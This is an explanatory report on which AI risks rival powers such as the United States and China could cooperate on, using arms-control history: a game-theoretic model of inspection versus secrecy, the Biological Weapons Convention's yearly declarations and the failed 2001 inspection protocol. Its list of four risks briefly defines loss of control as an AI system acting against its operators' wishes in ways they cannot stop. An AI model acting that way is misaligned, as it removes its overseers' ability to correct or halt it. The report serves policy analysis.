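# Which AI risks can rival powers cooperate on?

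## What would it mean for rival powers to cooperate on an AI risk?

International cooperation on AI risk means states acting jointly, or at least in coordination, to reduce the harm AI could do across borders. Cooperation is hardest between rivals. The most important rivals in AI are the United States and China, which lead the field and both hope to gain military and economic strength from it. In 2023, more than twenty governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged dangers from deliberate misuse of advanced AI and from systems that don't behave as their makers intend. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for a dialogue devoted to AI. Scientists had already cooperated more closely than officials. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025)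 reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead since.

### Degrees of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on common goals, then pursue those goals separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent about how to develop and use AI but took on no joint work. In collaboration, the parties do the work together, as when the American and British AI safety institutes (government bodies that study and test AI models) ran a joint testing exercise. Those two countries are allies, but rivals have collaborated too. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet teams worked together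 on ways of checking nuclear agreements. Washington and Beijing have also cooperated through agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency, which notably target criminals rather than the other government.

States can also bind themselves more or less tightly. The loosest form is a declaration, in which a state reports on its own activities and the others choose whether to believe it. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have a system of such declarations, made yearly.

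A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary or political step, such as a yearly declaration or a telephone line, meant to reduce suspicion without limiting anyone's weapons. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the modern practice to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two sides used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and to a 1972 agreement on naval incidents at sea. Some writers use the term much more broadly. The United Nations disarmament office's list, UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, includes aerial surveillance and restrictions on the number of weapons in use. The narrower sense is more useful here because agreeing to a hotline is a very different commitment from agreeing to a cap on missiles.

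Verification is checking, by inspection, measurement or other means, that a state is doing what it promised. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification for AI into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the computing a state has declared matches its description and follows the rules. The second, which requires more than accurate declarations, is to confirm that the state has no undeclared computing, such as a hidden data centre.

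A binding limit is a legal obligation not to have or do something, or not to exceed a set amount of it. Limits and verification often occur together, but one can exist without the other. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons from 2011, included inspections and data exchanges. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the next February, but both countries said they would keep to the caps (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). For a time, the caps remained as promises that neither side could properly check.

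The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons but has never provided for inspections. It opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975 and has 189 parties. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any they have, to help nobody else get them, and to prevent anyone on their territory from making them. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. But the treaty has no formal verification process or other routine way to detect violations, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that in December 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres again told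 a meeting of the parties in Geneva that the treaty lacks verification and a permanent body to assess new science.

### Four risks and where they come from

Four AI risks come up again and again in talk of cooperation between rivals.

- **AI-aided biological attack:** someone uses an AI model to help design, make or spread a pathogen.
- **AI-aided cyberattack:** someone uses AI to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code or run an intrusion.
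- **Military AI:** armed forces build AI into weapons, intelligence and command.
- **Loss of control:** an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot readily stop.

The first two threats come mainly from non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal gangs and individuals who act without a government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies both as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary reliability failures. The rivals build military AI deliberately, each partly with the other in mind. Loss of control also starts with the rivals, because their laboratories build the most capable systems, but neither government wants it.

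This sorting is imperfect. States are among the most capable cyberattackers, so an agreement against AI-aided hacking would affect tools that both governments use. States can also have biological weapons, as the Soviet programme showed. Still, the source of a threat affects how much a government could gain by cheating. A government could win a war by breaking a promise to limit military AI, but it would gain little by quietly breaking a promise to keep pathogen designs away from terrorists.

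The risks also differ in how often they have been observed. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), cyberattacks appear often in records of real AI incidents, while biological misuse does not. But the short record of biological misuse offers little reassurance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of such misuse when they test their own models, and judges that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years.

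### Why rivals do not simply inspect each other

If two rivals agree that a risk is real and that a limit would help both, each will still want to know that the other is keeping to the limit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why that demand so often prevents an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman ask why two states don't both limit their arms, when arming is expensive (about 2.2% of world output went to armed forces in 2016) and both could come out ahead by holding back. The usual answer is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its good behaviour could let inspectors in. But inspectors see things besides what they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack it.

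Their model has two states. B may arm in secret, and A watches. An attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If B does try, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is lower when A has only spies and satellites and higher when B opens its doors. B will keep the bargain only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is what B could gain by cheating. W is what B could expect from a conflict once newly armed, and V is what B gets if A catches and punishes it, so W − V is the gain from success. B succeeds with probability λ and spends k on the attempt. The left-hand side is what B risks. S is the surplus that the deal creates compared with its collapse, and B loses its reward if it arms successfully, which everyone can see, or if A detects a failed attempt. The factor δ discounts the next round's gains and losses relative to the present round's.

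For a given temptation, the inequality sets a minimum value of τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. A second condition, the security requirement, sets a maximum. Above that maximum, A learns so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm B than to honour the deal, and B can foresee this. If the maximum is below the minimum, no level of inspection can support an agreement; otherwise, any level between the two can.

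If spies and satellites already provide the minimum monitoring a deal needs, the problem does not arise because the parties need no inspectors. In the model, a deal is always possible when inspection reveals only whether each side is complying, however strong the temptation to cheat.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state, but the state loses 30 if its rival cheats undetected. The state thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the rival will cheat, and it loses nothing if inspectors catch the cheating. Inspections are mutual, so they expose the state's own secrets too.

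| Inspection | Cheating caught | Expected loss from undetected cheating | Secrets exposed | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5 × 1.00 × 30 = 15 | 0 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Light | 60% | 0.5 × 0.40 × 30 = 6 | 3 | 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 |
| Full | 95% | 0.5 × 0.05 × 30 = 0.75 | 12 | 10 − 0.75 − 12 = −2.75 |

Only light inspection pays. Moving from light to full removes another 5.25 of expected loss from cheating but gives away 9 more in secrets.

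The calculation holds the chance of cheating at 0.5 throughout, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model a rival who expects inspectors is less likely to cheat because it might be caught. Including that effect would make light inspection look better than it does in the table. With full inspection, the agreement would still be worth only 10 − 12 = −2 even if the rival never cheated.

It would help if inspection revealed less or if the two sides had a bigger shared stake. Full inspection would be better than the light version if it exposed secrets worth less than 8.25. If the agreement were worth 16 instead of 10, even the version with no inspection would yield a net gain, of 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise argues that the more an AI agreement lowers the odds of a catastrophe that would hurt both sides, the more each side loses by abandoning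 it.

### How well the argument holds up

Iraq is one of three historical settings that Coe and Vaynman draw on for evidence. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it blocked involved presidential palaces or the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons work and protected Saddam Hussein's life. Saddam feared the inspectors with good reason, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to bring down his regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

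Between the world wars, the naval powers capped their large warships without using inspectors, because battleships take years to build and spies can count them. Talks on limiting armies and air forces failed. Those limits would have needed inspectors, and in 1932 the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how depleted its stocks of war material were.

The third setting, the Cold War, contains the most encouraging case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to police a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The treaty went through after negotiators settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one missile factory that could detect whether an outgoing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The trade-off between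 verification and secrecy had eased, both because engineering had improved and because political leaders in Moscow had concluded that their generals were mostly protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence.

Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how large the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Because they chose their cases for variety, they also cannot show how often something else was to blame.

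The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, offers a rival explanation and doubts that the details of inspection matter much. NIPP (2026) argues that hostile states will not limit what they consider critical to their aims, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep negotiations going. The second claim is the bigger problem for Coe and Vaynman, in whose model detected cheating leads to punishment. If it doesn't, a higher chance of detection deters nobody. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks whether adversaries will negotiate in the first place.

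The trade-off looks severe for AI, at least where the aim is to limit what a rival builds. Coe and Vaynman argue that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because a warship is large and doesn't look like anything civilian. An AI model is software, and the same model can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. Inspectors would have to enter data centres that may also hold a company's most valuable secrets and some of its government's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that checking AI development with current methods would require so much openness that it could give technology to a competitor and speed up the race. It proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that, like the missile-factory sensor, would confirm compliance and disclose little else. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such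 checks, but many of the technologies still have to be built or stress-tested.

Other forms of cooperation require much less. Bucknall and colleagues compared areas of safety research and found that rivals can work together on some of them while revealing little. A hotline needs no inspectors, and a government that warns its rival about a terrorist group discloses only what the warning itself reveals.

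## What have yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention achieved?

By 15 April each year, parties to the BWC should send the United Nations forms about their high-security laboratories, defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. These declarations are called confidence-building measures (CBMs). Nobody checks them, which spares governments the trade-off between inspection and secrecy that has defeated other arms agreements, but rivals have to take each other's declarations on trust. The exchange began in 1987, so there is a long record of what rivals gain from unverified declarations.

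### How the system grew

The parties created the measures at their second review conference, in September 1986. By then, the United States suspected that an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had come from weapons work. The stated aim was "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". States would exchange information on high-security laboratories, abnormal outbreaks, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists.

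The conference left the details to experts. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), representatives of 39 countries met in spring 1987 and wrote guidelines on which laboratories to include and what made an outbreak abnormal. They produced forms for three of the four subjects, but not for the fourth, publication. The first exchange was due by 15 October 1987. The UN secretariat said its regular budget would not cover the work, and the parties never explicitly committed to paying for it.

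The third review conference, in 1991, made the largest changes. It added a section on national biodefence programmes, and new forms on legislation, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine factories. Until then, the forms had not covered a state's biodefence programme as a whole or whether it had ever had an offensive one.

Later changes were mostly administrative. Until 2006, UN staff compiled the returns, untranslated and in six languages, into a printed document that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages. They had no explicit authority to remind states that were late. The sixth review conference that year set up the Implementation Support Unit, a small secretariat that sends reminders and runs a website for the returns. In 2011 the parties revised the forms slightly and dropped the one on scientific contacts. They have not changed the forms since.

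The treaty doesn't mention the yearly declarations, which the parties originally described as "politically binding". For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts between May 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees still disagreed over whether "politically binding" meant that a state had to file a declaration.

### What the forms cover

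A state now completes six forms and a cover sheet called Form 0. The list of gaps below draws mainly on governments' proposals for improving the forms and on the interviews by Shearer and colleagues.

| Form | What a state reports | What the return can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whether it has nothing, or nothing new, to declare on each form | States complete it in different ways, which muddies the statistics |
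| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories with very high safety standards | Work on dangerous pathogens in laboratories with lower containment |
| A, part 2 | National biodefence research and development programmes | Military biomedical work in other countries; possibly civilian programmes, because the wording is unclear |
| B | Outbreaks of disease or toxin poisoning that depart from the normal pattern | Recent events, since returns cover the previous calendar year |
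| C | How it encourages publication of relevant research | The research programmes behind the publications |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | How officials apply them |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | Offensive work still under way |
| G | Factories that make human vaccines | Factories that make animal vaccines; possibly plants that only a foreign authority has licensed |

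Some of these gaps exist because the forms are old. In the 1980s, staff numbers and laboratory space gave a rough idea of what a site could do. Several of the experts pointed out that small teams can now do research that once required growing dangerous pathogens in bulk, and that much of the relevant capacity belongs to universities and companies. They also thought parts of the forms were now redundant, because anyone can search for scientific papers and outbreak reports online.

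Other gaps would be hard to close. A country with a large research sector could find it prohibitively difficult to list all its lower-containment laboratories. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma, in which simpler forms might attract more returns but contain less useful information, while more demanding forms might deter states from filing.

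### Who files, and who reads

Participation was poor for decades and has improved a good deal since about 2017.

| Year | Returns | Share of parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | at least 9% |
| 1996 | 52 | at least 28% |
| 2003 | 35 | at least 19% |
| 2011 | 69 | at least 37% |
| 2016 | 83 | at least 45% |
| 2021 | 92 | 50% |
| 2023 | 104 | 56% |
| 2024 | 113 | about 60% |

The shares before 2021 are minimums because they are each year's returns divided by 183, the number of states that were parties in early 2022. Fewer states were parties in earlier years, so the true shares were higher, though they never reached half.

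Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told the parties in August 2025 that 102 returns had arrived by the middle of that month, 14 more than at the same point in 2024, and that he expected another record (United Nations, 2025). The number of parties that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. Feakes attributed much of the rise to outreach, including 55 training events since 2022. Donations from individual governments paid for most of this work, and he warned that the progress could reverse if the donations stopped.

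Most returns are closed to the public. In 2023, states published 31 of the 104, and by August 2025 they had made about 35% of that year's returns public. Other parties can read all of them, but few seem to. The unit surveyed national contact points, the officials responsible for preparing returns, at a workshop in late 2024. Of the 60 or so who answered, 29% never looked at other countries' returns, 30% hardly ever did and 7% did regularly. Intelligence analysts may read the returns more closely, but the survey didn't cover them.

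There is no official measure of how complete or accurate the returns are, because the parties have not given the unit a mandate to analyse them. Many of the experts who spoke to Shearer and colleagues worried about missing or wrong information. Some suspected particular states of hiding prohibited work, and several thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating. But there are innocent explanations too. Governments differ over what counts as biodefence, translators choose different words for key terms, and a small ministry may not know about every relevant laboratory.

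States receive a reminder three months before the deadline. A state that files nothing is shown as a blank in a table but faces no penalty. If a state files a false declaration, no official body compares it with other evidence or asks for a correction. Another government can use the treaty's complaint procedures, but it will need evidence from other sources.

### The Soviet returns

The Soviet Union, and later Russia, has filed a declaration every year since 1987, one of the best records of any government. For the first several of those years, the Soviet Union also had a huge biological weapons programme.

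*Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) draws on visits to 16 of the Soviet programme's facilities and interviews with more than 100 of its scientists. A secret decree launched the modern programme in 1971. The Soviet Union joined the BWC in 1972, and the next year its leaders created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that would carry out much of the weapons work. The programme eventually employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, including roughly 30,000 at Biopreparat and about 15,000 in a directorate of the defence ministry. In the winter of 1987, the year countries first exchanged declarations, Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan to develop new agents, build two production plants and expand the capacity to make smallpox.

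None of the Soviet returns acknowledged an offensive programme. A false return would not have been hard to write. Many Biopreparat sites also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some for export, so a return could describe a site's civilian business accurately and leave out the weapons work. Staff lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, and few knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute, so an official could have compiled a badly inaccurate return in good faith.

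Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it. The British and American governments then pressed Gorbachev in private. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted that the work had continued in breach of the treaty. In its declaration that year, Russia used the new Form F to acknowledge an offensive programme that had lasted from 1946 until March 1992. British and American officials thought the account incomplete. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, moved to the United States the same year and later published a much fuller account.

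Form F therefore helped a little, because it gave Russia a standard place to record an admission. But Russia made the admission only after defectors had exposed the programme, which the five earlier rounds of returns had done nothing to reveal. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the returns had barely raised the chance of detection, so they could hardly have deterred cheating.

### What Moscow believed about American biodefence

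The measures were also supposed to prevent unfounded suspicion. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 but kept a programme to defend against them, and many people in the Soviet programme believed this defensive work was a cover for continued weapons work.

The belief was partly official doctrine. Smithson describes a system of clearances in which scientists learned more at each level. At the second level, their superiors told them their research would serve only to defend against an aggressive American weapons programme. At the third, they learned their own work was offensive. Managers often urged them to make better and stronger weapons than America's.

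American intelligence had encouraged the Soviet Union's mistaken belief that the United States was still developing biological weapons in secret. It passed Moscow false information through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who was spying for the FBI and CIA. The Soviet leadership stepped up its own work on biological weapons in January 1973, at about the time it received such reports.

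The timing doesn't prove that the deception caused the expansion. A decree launched the modern programme in 1971, and the programme's promoters had other motives. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded the leadership that it needed weapons based on the latest biotechnology, and Biopreparat's director thought such weapons offered the advantage of surprise and cost far less than other arms. Fear of the United States probably helped to keep the programme going, but the American threat was also a convenient justification to give the staff.

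The American returns did not dispel Soviet fears of an American offensive programme. Biopreparat was already 14 years old by the time of the first exchange, and the forms had no section on biodefence programmes until the 1991 revision. Even a fuller return might have made little difference, since an officer who believed that Washington was lying about its laboratories would have expected it to lie on the forms too. Alibek is only one witness, but he had held a senior post in the Soviet programme for years, and he became convinced that the United States had no offensive programme only after touring American sites in December 1991.

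Similar suspicions persist. NTI's *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development* reports that in 2022 Russia accused the United States of backing biological weapons work in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine firmly deny. In 2024, satellite images of a major expansion at Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian laboratory with historical links to biological weapons, caused alarm abroad. Russia and the United States are among the handful of countries that filed declarations every year from 1987 to 2021.

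Suspicion is also a poor guide to who has weapons. In their introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a study of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. It concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, three only considered one, and the other 18 probably never had one. A country that arms because it wrongly suspects its neighbour can start an arms race, so a declaration that a rival could believe would be very valuable.

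### Are weak declarations better than none?

Shearer and colleagues judge that the declarations have had no meaningful effect on confidence that states are complying. They blame low participation, doubts about accuracy, lack of analysis and restricted access. Officials who see no use for the declarations put little effort into preparing them, which makes them even less useful.

Critics also worry that false declarations could mislead other countries, though the Soviet case offers only limited support for this. Moscow's declarations concealed its biological weapons programme but don't seem to have reassured Washington, which accused the Soviet Union in the 1980s of violating the treaty. False declarations may do more harm when they come from a country that nobody is watching closely.

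Defenders of the returns point to what governments learn about themselves by preparing them. To complete the forms, officials have to find out which laboratories their country has, who runs them and which laws apply. Many delegates told Shearer and colleagues that this work had improved their understanding of their country's biosecurity and strengthened contacts between agencies. Poorer countries can also use returns to find partners for research or assistance, and by August 2025 experts from 22 countries had shared advice on preparing them. Defenders rarely say that the returns prove anything, and Feakes told the parties that CBMs were not designed to assess compliance and were no substitute for verification.

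A yearly declaration also gives other governments a baseline. Once a state has named a laboratory and described its purpose, they can compare the description with satellite images, scientific papers or a defector's account, and ask about any discrepancy. According to the United Nations transcript, the Swiss and Panamanian delegates suggested in 2025 that some of today's voluntary forms could become the basis for declarations under a future verification system, and Panama added that they could help show inspectors where to look.

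The domestic benefits seem real, but they are largest in countries still organising their biosecurity, which are seldom the countries that rivals fear. The baseline matters more for the United States, Russia and China, all of which have filed every year since at least 1989. Its value still depends on somebody reading the returns and having independent evidence to compare them with. It is also unclear what Russia and China gain from the exchange. Shearer and colleagues name no Russian or Chinese official among their participants, although three delegates asked not to be listed.

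Yearly declarations probably work best when governments are simply unsure about something, such as what a new laboratory is for. A government that suspects another of deliberate deception has little reason to change its mind because of what that state declares.

### Proposals for fuller transparency

Some reformers would keep the existing forms and help states use them better. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a study by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), suggests that AI could flag inconsistencies in a state's own reports. It also proposes distributed ledgers, which are shared digital records that make tampering evident, to show when officials created or changed an entry. No state had yet used either tool for BWC reporting. Both would catch careless mistakes, and a ledger could expose a later attempt to rewrite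 the record, but they would not have caught the Soviet Union if it had lied consistently from the start.

NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wants to go further. In August 2025 it published six proposals for measures between self-reporting and a full verification system:

- define the kinds of weapons programme that transparency measures should guard against;
- explore whether AI analysis of public information can detect signs of illicit work;
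- run a pilot project in which visitors to a site collect samples and data;
- modernise the CBMs;
- develop a joint process through which states can demonstrate and assess compliance;
- strengthen the support unit, as a step towards a permanent organisation for the treaty.

Analyzing public information is useful in a dispute between rivals because it doesn't require permission from the country under scrutiny. But biological weapons plants have few distinctive features visible from outside. Satellite images could show that Sergiev Posad-6 was growing but not what its staff meant to do there. Site visits could reveal more, but they would bring back the problem of secrecy. NTI acknowledges this problem in saying that its pilot project should balance transparency against the protection of intellectual property. In an essay for *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues argue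 that transparency is necessary but not sufficient to reduce biological arms racing.

Governments have argued mostly about the forms. Russia wants states to report military biomedical work they carry out abroad, as well as factories that make animal vaccines. Several experts in the 2024 interview study considered these proposals politically motivated and feared that the one on military work abroad would cast suspicion on legitimate research partnerships. One was interested in the information in principle but expected somebody to misuse it for disinformation. Switzerland has backed a proposal for the support unit to compile factual information from the returns so that parties can follow trends. Iran asked for clearer limits on the unit's sources and wanted to exclude open sources.

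These disputes have recurred in the working group that the parties set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates agreed a section on CBMs on 21 August 2026, after the United States and Iran had asked for more time to consider it. The section is a compromise between proposals for changing the forms and proposals for other, voluntary transparency measures. The agreement is provisional, because if the parties do not adopt the whole report, no state has to stand by the sections it has accepted. The group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026.

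## Why did the attempt to add inspections to the convention fail?

Between 1991 and 2001, parties to the BWC tried to add inspections to it. By the spring of 2001 they had a nearly complete text that most of the negotiating governments were ready to accept. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that the inspections would catch hardly any violators and would still expose American secrets.

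### Ten years of drafting

The work began in September 1991, when the third review conference asked government experts to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. It assessed 21 measures, including twelve that could be carried out off-site, such as surveying scientific publications or watching from satellites, and nine that required going to the site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records and taking samples. The experts concluded that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but that some combinations could raise confidence.

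A special conference in 1994 then set up the Ad Hoc Group, which began work in 1995 on a draft protocol, an addition to the treaty that would bind the states that joined it. The group's instructions were hard to satisfy because they required measures to apply to "all relevant facilities and activities" and also be "as non-intrusive as possible" (Dando and Whitby, 2025). The group also had to negotiate over Article X, on peaceful exchanges of biological technology (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2023). Countries that wanted easier access to that technology could therefore demand it in return for accepting inspections.

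From 1997 the group worked on a "rolling text", with square brackets around disputed wording. The text had grown to 343 pages by 30 March 2001, when Tóth, who chaired this group too, replaced it with his own "composite text", which proposed a compromise on every remaining dispute.

### What the text required

The Arms Control Association described the composite text as a tiered system of declarations, visits and investigations.

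Declarations would have resembled the yearly CBMs, except that states would have had to make them. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, went through the requirements article by article. Within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, a state would report any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date the convention began to bind it, and its defensive work over the previous ten years. By 30 April each year it would then declare:

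- its biodefence programmes and facilities;
- all its maximum-containment laboratories;
- high-containment laboratories larger than 100 square metres, if they made vaccines or certain other products or genetically modified a listed pathogen or toxin;
- containment facilities for plant diseases, above the same size;
- certain other work with listed pathogens and toxins, and certain production plants.

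A new international organisation would have sent staff to randomly selected declared sites to check whether the declarations were accurate. The host would have had about two weeks' notice. A team of up to four people would have spent two days at each site, hearing a briefing from the managers, touring the site and talking to staff. The host government would have decided how much access to give. States could also have asked one another to clarify a declaration, which might have led to a further visit.

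If a violation was suspected, investigators could have gone to the site of an alleged attack or suspicious outbreak, or into a facility that another state accused of weapons work. A facility investigation would have needed majority support on the organisation's executive council. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a tougher rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it.

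### The American objections

The Ad Hoc Group met again in late July 2001. About 55 states were taking part in the negotiation, and statements on behalf of more than 50 of them backed the composite text as the basis for a final agreement, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002). Then, on 25 July, the American negotiator Donald Mahley said the United States could not support the text even with changes.

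Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, argued that inspectors would mostly look in the wrong places. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities. The protocol would cover an almost arbitrary selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Most visits would also be to countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley considered the least likely to be making weapons.

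Suppose, as an invented example, that a state declares 50 sites, secretly uses one of them for weapons and receives five random visits a year. Visitors have a 5/50, or 10%, chance of reaching the weapons site in any one year. If they have a one-in-five chance of finding something suspicious during a two-day visit there, the yearly chance of detection is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. Over five years, it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10%. If the state does the work at an undeclared site, random visits will never find it.

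Mahley also said that more intrusive inspections wouldn't help. Washington had considered the most extensive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not give useful, accurate or complete information. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, no level of inspection could reveal the minimum that a deal needed, and more intrusive inspections would only increase the risk to secrets.

Biodefence was one of those secrets. The United States had the largest declared programme, so it had the most to lose by describing its defences to people who might want to defeat them. But requiring countries to declare less would leave a cheat more places to hide. Mahley gave no examples of what Washington wanted to protect, but some emerged in September 2001, when news reports revealed several secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. A Pentagon agency had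 built a small plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment. The plant could have made anthrax, but it produced only harmless bacteria. Officials said the projects were defensive and that the need to keep such work secret had contributed to the rejection.

The Nevada plant supports both sides of the argument. It suggests that a small weapons plant would be very hard to find. It also shows why other countries might want to inspect American biodefence laboratories, since from outside nobody could have distinguished this project from an offensive one.

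The other worry was that inspections would expose company secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of the company's market, and the layout of its equipment can show how the company keeps costs down. A company could have refused to show inspectors these details, but Mahley feared that a refusal would look like guilt and that competitors or hostile governments would exploit it.

Some of the American complaints concerned other countries' demands. One delegation wanted to delete the references to confidential business information, and another demand was to dissolve separate export-control arrangements for members of the protocol. The United States was not going to give up the Australia Group, in which supplier countries coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. Some defenders of the American decision therefore argue that the talks would have broken down anyway. It's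 hard to know, because after the American announcement the other countries no longer had to decide whether to accept the protocol. Rissanen (2001), in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, reports that Cuba and Iran were the harshest critics of the decision, while China and India joined a collective statement but made no individual comment.

### What supporters said, and what trial visits found

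Pearson and colleagues called the rejection a huge mistake and thought the United States was holding the protocol to an impossible standard. When John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, complained that November that cheats would not have declared their secret programmes, they replied that no state would ever sign an agreement to declare its current violations. The protocol was meant to be an additional tool, making declarations compulsory and giving other states a procedure for pursuing omissions and oddities. It would also have required members to criminalise biological weapons work, which could have hampered terrorists.

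American opinion was divided too. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the text of Mahley's testimony to Congress two weeks before the rejection, notes that another witness, James Leonard, disagreed. Leonard had led the American negotiators when the convention was drafted. He acknowledged the protocol's imperfections but thought completing it would make the United States safer.

The best argument for random visits is that they would have made declared sites less attractive places to cheat. A government that wanted to avoid even a 2% risk at its best-equipped plants would have had to build a hidden one, which costs more and gives spies and defectors more to find. Because declarations were compulsory, the discovery of an undeclared plant would have been strong evidence of a violation by itself.

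Another of the supporters' replies is weaker. Bolton said the protocol would give violators a stamp of approval, and Pearson and colleagues answered that violators would probably refuse to join for fear of exposure. If so, the inspectors would never have reached the countries that mattered most. A refusal to join would have been a warning sign, though many innocent states also stay out of treaties or take years to ratify them.

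Several governments had tried out visits. Canada and the Netherlands ran a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant during VEREX, and Britain ran practice inspections at pharmaceutical sites. Australia, the Nordic countries, and Britain jointly with Brazil held trials during the negotiation. Their reports were broadly favourable. Experienced visitors could usually tell whether a declaration matched the site, and hosts could protect trade secrets by covering equipment, choosing the route or showing only part of a document.

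These trials are decent evidence against the objection about company secrets. They are much weaker evidence about whether inspections can catch cheats, because the hosts were volunteers and none was hiding a weapons programme.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq concealed its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors who had far stronger powers than the protocol would have provided. They visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main plant for producing biological agents, within months, and Iraq passed it off as a civilian factory. Iraq admitted making biological agents only in July 1995, after inspectors had shown that it had imported tonnes more growth medium than its hospitals could have used. It admitted much more the next month, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Disproving the cover story took the inspectors four years, repeated visits and trade records from foreign suppliers.

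### Why chemical inspections were easier to accept

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors and a permanent organisation, opened for signature in 1993, while VEREX was still meeting. Many negotiators took it as their model, which Mahley considered a basic mistake.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed for a large attack | Usually tonnes | Kilograms can be enough, grown from a tiny starter culture |
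| Sites that matter | A limited number of plants making key ingredients | Almost any sizeable biological laboratory or factory |
| What gives a site away | Equipment for toxic and corrosive materials | Often nothing, since vaccine makers use the same fermenters and dryers |
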